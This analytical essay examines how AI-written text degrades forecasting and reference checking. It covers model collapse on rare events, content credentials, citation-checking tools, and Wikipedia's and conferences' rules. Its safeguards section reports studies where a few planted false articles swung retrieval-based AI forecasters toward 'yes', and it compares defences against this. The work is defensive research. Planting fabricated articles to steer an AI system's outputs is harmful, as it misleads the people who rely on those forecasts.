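A model that writes fluently but has lost information about rare events is a greater concern for forecasters than one that produces gibberish. People often want forecasts of rare events, such as bank failures, coups and sudden changes in policy, and average test scores can hide the loss. Suppose that 1 per cent of a test concerns rare events, and that the old model has the same error rate on that part as on the rest. If a new model makes twice as many errors on rare events but 2 per cent fewer on everything else, its average error will be about 1 per cent lower than the old model's.

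The loss can also be hard to see in Brier scores. If an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5 per cent can expect a score of 0.0475. A forecaster who says 1 per cent, relying on a model that has lost most earlier cases, can expect an only slightly worse score of 0.0491. But an insurer who used the 1 per cent figure would charge only a fifth of the premium needed to cover expected claims.

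Facts about events since 2022 have a different weakness, because the text collected about them has included AI writing from the beginning. Developers can still learn about the 2008 financial crisis from older collections, in which people wrote nearly everything, but they have no equally clean archive for 2025. Keeping every crawl preserves the human reports in it but doesn't remove the AI text collected with them. The theory that error levels off doesn't solve this problem, because the level depends on the first model's error, and the theory assumes that model was trained on clean data.

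The damage could be greater for obscure subjects. If AI wrote 90 per cent of the pages about a small company, the permanent error in Dohmatob's formula would be 14 times as large as if AI wrote 24 per cent of them at the same quality. Accurate rewrites would do little harm by that measure. But if the one local reporter who covered the company mentioned an unpaid debt and the rewrites left it out, a model trained only on the rewrites would have no information about the debt.

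Retrieval helps with recent events, but it searches the same web, which mixes human and AI-written text. A forecasting system also still needs its model's training to judge how often a company in that position goes bankrupt. Kang's tests use collections from 2020 or earlier, so they wouldn't detect a gap in knowledge about 2025.

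## Which safeguards work, and what they cost

A developer can filter training text once, before training, but a forecasting system has to screen articles for reliability every time it searches. Researchers have tested several screening methods, and some of them discard a lot of genuine news.

### Safeguards inside forecasting systems

An allow-list admits articles only from chosen publishers. Lu and Zhang kept the 2,000 publishers, out of about 10,600, that appeared most often in their archive. Five false articles from obscure sites moved 74 per cent of eligible forecasts to "yes" without the list and 14 per cent with it, which is about the chance rate. The clean Brier score hardly changed (0.250 without the list and 0.248 with it).

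The list works only if somebody has verified the publisher's identity. In a crawled archive, the publisher's name is just text, so Lu and Zhang recommend signed feeds or verified domains. Even a verified domain can change hands, as happened with the newspapers that Brown Brothers Media bought. The list may also do more harm on questions unlike those in the test. Most of the test questions came from prediction markets, whose subjects tend to attract wide coverage. A question about a small company may depend on one local newspaper, which the list could exclude along with the content farms.

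Lu and Zhang also had the system make a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and report the median. This improved the clean Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because the model no longer treated heavy coverage as a sign that the event would happen. It also removed nearly all the effect of a single false article, which then raised the average forecast by about 3 percentage points.

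Suppose the separate forecasts are 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 90 per cent, and the last comes from a false article. The median is 15 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent without the false article. But if most of the forecasts come from false articles, the median will be one of those forecasts. With five false articles, 52 per cent of eligible forecasts still moved to "yes". The method also prevents the model from combining two articles that each contain half of the relevant information. A score of 0.222 is still worse than the 0.159 this model achieved with no news.

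A third safeguard removed articles whose wording a language model scored as too predictable. It removed all the invented articles in the basic test, at a threshold that discarded 5 per cent of genuine ones. But predictable wording is a sign of AI authorship, not of falsehood, so the filter would also discard accurate AI-written reports.

Zhang and Stadie tested two safeguards on stronger models. In the first, the model judged each retrieved passage and dropped any that it thought somebody had fabricated. In the second, the researchers divided the archive into eight parts, had a separate run search each part, and took the median of the eight forecasts. They also measured what each safeguard did when there were no false articles:

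| Safeguard | Decisions changed | Decisions changed by a plain re-run | Genuine passages discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| Divided retrieval | 21% | 9% | none |
| Both | 29% | 9% | 39% |

With both safeguards, one invented article reversed 11 per cent of opposing forecasts, close to the 9 per cent that reverse by chance. The system needed 48 model calls instead of one, because each of its eight runs used five calls to judge passages and one to make a forecast. The share of forecasts too small to act on also rose, from 62 to 76 per cent. The researchers found no clear loss of accuracy from either safeguard alone, but these systems were already poor at forecasting short-term share prices.

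Only someone who controls an archive's index can divide it, so a system that searches the open web can't use the combination. It has only the filter that discards a third of its genuine news. In both studies, determined attackers still got past the safeguards.

### Signed content

Digital signatures could provide the verified identity that an allow-list needs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI, publishes a free standard for signed records called Content Credentials. A camera or program computes a short code from a file's contents and stores it in a record of how the file was made, including any use of AI. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the code later, and it won't match the stored one if somebody has changed the protected part of the file.

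The camera or program signs this record, and a publisher can add a signed statement of its identity. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations, keeps a list of verified publishers and names the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada among the first to join. A certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, according to IPTC (2026), but most of the expense comes from adapting a newsroom's publishing systems.

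IPTC's *Media Provenance* states that its list of verified publishers makes "no claims about the truth of the publisher's content". If KPMG had digitally signed its report on AI, the signature would have shown that the report came from KPMG, but the descriptions of its supposed AI users would still have been wrong. Identity checks on survey panels have a similar limit.

Adoption of content credentials is uneven. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach them to AI-generated content, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. But *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, a blog post from the software company SoftwareSeni, cites a Reuters Institute figure that under 1 per cent of news images and videos carry credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, written by the standard's promoters, calls 2025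 a turning point but acknowledges that the work has been slow and frustrating.

Credentials are also easy to lose, because screenshots and most uploads strip them (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). LinkedIn shows an icon on images with valid credentials but removes the underlying data, so a reader who saves the image can't check the credentials.

A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence of a fake. If 1 per cent of genuine pictures carry credentials and no fakes do, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 0.99. If 90 per cent of genuine pictures did, the multiplier would be 0.1. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will eventually become a warning sign, but for that to happen, far more genuine pictures would need credentials and platforms would have to preserve them.

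A valid credential isn't fully reliable either. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that people could change the displayed date of a signed image, and in some cases its location, without the checking tools noticing. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a demonstration that the camera could sign an AI image. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Credentials can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

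IPTC replies that recent versions have fixed the problems found in early ones. But Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions 2.2 to 2.4, and IPTC's document links to 2.4. They say that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns, and they advise against relying on the system yet for journalism or legal evidence. For now, a valid credential helps support a claim about a picture's origin, but an analyst should still compare the picture with other records.

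The standard now covers text as well, but this does little about rewritten news. A rewrite is a new text, so the original article's signature doesn't carry over to it, and a content farm could truthfully sign the rewrite as its own.

### Archives with reliable dates

An archive can show that a text existed by a certain date. In Lu and Zhang's news archive, collected between June 2024 and September 2025, the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so the researchers instead used the time when the crawler fetched each article. Capture dates can expose circular sourcing, as dates did with Wikipedia's "fluffle" claim, though they can't show when somebody wrote a page.

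Collections frozen before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 contain very little AI-written text. When Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, checked its own records, its detector flagged no new articles from before the release. Researchers who later checked student edits going back to 2015 got the same result (Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*).

A forecaster can use such a collection to estimate base rates, such as how often refinery startups raised the money for their first project. It has to be a stored copy, because the owner of a live page dated 2019 may have rewritten it last week. Old collections contain human errors and forgeries, including the "Brazilian aardvark". They also don't cover later events, so a base rate from years of cheap borrowing may be misleading when interest rates are high.

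### Looking up references

Software can check a paper's references against catalogues of published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five such tools on 104 references from three documents. People had checked each one by hand and found problems with 33, ranging from wrong identifiers to works they couldn't trace. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, calculated from the other two.

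| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

A flag from any of these tools is weak evidence. If one reference in a hundred were bad, about 98 per cent of RefChecker's flags would be false alarms. HalRef's flags carried no information in this test, although its developer designed it for papers in one format.

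The tools are better at clearing references. When RefChecker passed a reference, the odds of a problem fell by a factor of about 16. That estimate could be well off, because RefChecker passed only one bad reference and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. Still, it makes sense to let the software clear what it can and have a person look up the rest, which would be about 25 references for a paper with 50 good ones.

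Tests that use only invented references can't show how often a tool wrongly flags real ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that another tool flagged 94 of 100 invented citations from NeurIPS papers, but a tool that flagged every reference would have scored 100 on the same test.

### Rules for papers with invented references

In 2026, after the ACL conference had accepted its papers, an automated system looked for suspicious citations, and senior organisers checked each one by hand. They found citations to non-existent works in over 100 papers and rejected all of those papers. Because the rule applied whether a person or a model had made up the reference, the organisers did not have to prove AI use, which is often impossible.

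NeurIPS took a milder view of the invented citations in its 2025 papers. It told Fortune that authors might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a work and asked it to format the citation. In that case the citation is wrong but the work may exist. GPTZero's chief executive says another conference, ICLR, has hired the company to check future submissions.

NeurIPS also used Pangram to screen its 2026 position paper submissions for AI-written text. It rejected 178 of them, or 18.4 per cent, and requested evidence of substantial human work for another 123 (NeurIPS, 2026). This screening enforces a rule about authorship, but it doesn't check the papers' evidence.

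arXiv has the harshest penalty. Under the policy that FlowingData (2026) reproduces, "incontrovertible evidence" that authors didn't check a model's output, such as an invented reference, brings a one-year ban. After that, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. In July 2026 arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat softer practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said the second condition applies "in a number of cases" and typically ends after three reviewed papers. Co-authors usually share responsibility if they agreed to be listed.

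The reasoning behind the ban is that one unchecked reference makes everything else in a paper untrustworthy. That seems too strong for a paper with one bad reference out of fifty, but the ban does give authors a good reason to check. The threat depends on detection, however, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that most invented references get past arXiv's moderators. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police the rule at scale. Sigurðsson himself says that detection tools don't stay useful for long because AI and its users keep changing.

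### Wikipedia's checks on claims

A tool that only checks whether cited sources exist can miss most bad AI-written articles. In summer 2025, Wiki Education examined 178 of the 3,078 Wikipedia articles by its participants, all of which Pangram had flagged as AI-written. Only 7 per cent of the 178 had fake sources, but more than two thirds contained claims that didn't appear in the real sources cited for them.

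About half the staff spent a month on the check, and the organisation says that verifying such articles takes far longer than researching and writing new ones would. The staff reviewed only flagged articles, so the study doesn't show how often human-written ones have the same fault.

Wiki Education now uses the detector only to decide what to check. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the contributor to quote the passage that supports each claim. Text that passes this check can return, even if AI wrote it. This is a better use of a detector than the NeurIPS rule, at least for anyone who cares mainly about accuracy, because the final decision depends on the evidence.

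In late 2025, 5 per cent of participants triggered an AI-detection alert in a live article. Wiki Education had expected about 25 per cent to add AI text if the earlier trend had continued. Training and warnings may well have caused the difference, but there was no comparison group. Some participants may instead have learned to avoid detection, and Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses.

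Wikipedia's volunteer editors have also tightened its rules. In 2025 they allowed administrators to delete some AI-generated articles quickly (404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). On 20 March 2026 the English edition banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content (404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own prose. They may also use one to translate articles from other editions if they know the language and check the original's sources (heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

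Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content will remove some accurate text, but it saves editors from checking every claim in articles that take seconds to produce. The speed of AI writing was a large part of the case for the ban. Before it was adopted, a suspected bot had written several articles, and the editor who proposed the ban warned that an AI agent can run "24 hours per day" (Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

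### Counting origins instead of reports

An analyst can't divide the web into eight parts or ban anyone from publishing, but she can find out where her reports came from. Suppose she starts with a 20 per cent probability that a battery factory will close by June, and then finds five reports that it will. She follows links and footnotes, compares dates and looks for shared mistakes:

| Report | What she finds | Origin |
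|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | Its reporter interviewed two workers who had received dismissal notices | A |
| National news site | It links to the local newspaper and adds nothing | A |
| Industry blog | It names no source, but misspells the manager's name as the newspaper did | Probably A |
| Consultancy report | Its footnote leads to the blog | A |
| Regional radio station | Its reporter read a closure notice in a government register | B |

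If five independent reports each had a likelihood ratio of 4, they would raise the odds from 0.25 to 256, a probability of 99.6 per cent. If the five reports came from only two independent origins, the odds would be 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4, a probability of 80 per cent.

She should then ask whether the two origins could share a mistake. The workers' notices and the register entry might both concern a round of redundancies that somebody misread as a closure. Suppose each origin would report a closure with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the two are fully dependent, so that either both report a closure or neither does. The combined likelihood ratio is then 8.5 instead of 16, and the estimate falls to 68 per cent. Reading the register entry herself would probably settle the matter and take less time than finding a sixth article.

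A cautious rule for reports that can't be traced is to assign them to an origin already on the list, so that they don't change the estimate until the analyst learns more. This can make the estimate too low. If the blog had done its own reporting, there would be three origins, and the analyst would estimate 80 per cent when 94 was justified. On average, a wrong estimate raises the Brier score by the square of its distance from the justified one, or 0.020 in this case. Counting all five reports as independent when there are only two origins adds 0.038, nearly twice as much.

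Zhang and Stadie suggest that forecasting systems group near-identical articles and count each group as one source. They also suggest a rule that discounts events reported by only one source. This rule would need no extra model calls in systems like the AIA Forecaster, whose supervisor already notes some of these cases. Neither they nor Lu and Zhang tested these ideas. They could also discount genuine news, because the first report of a real event has only one source, and nobody knows how much would be affected.
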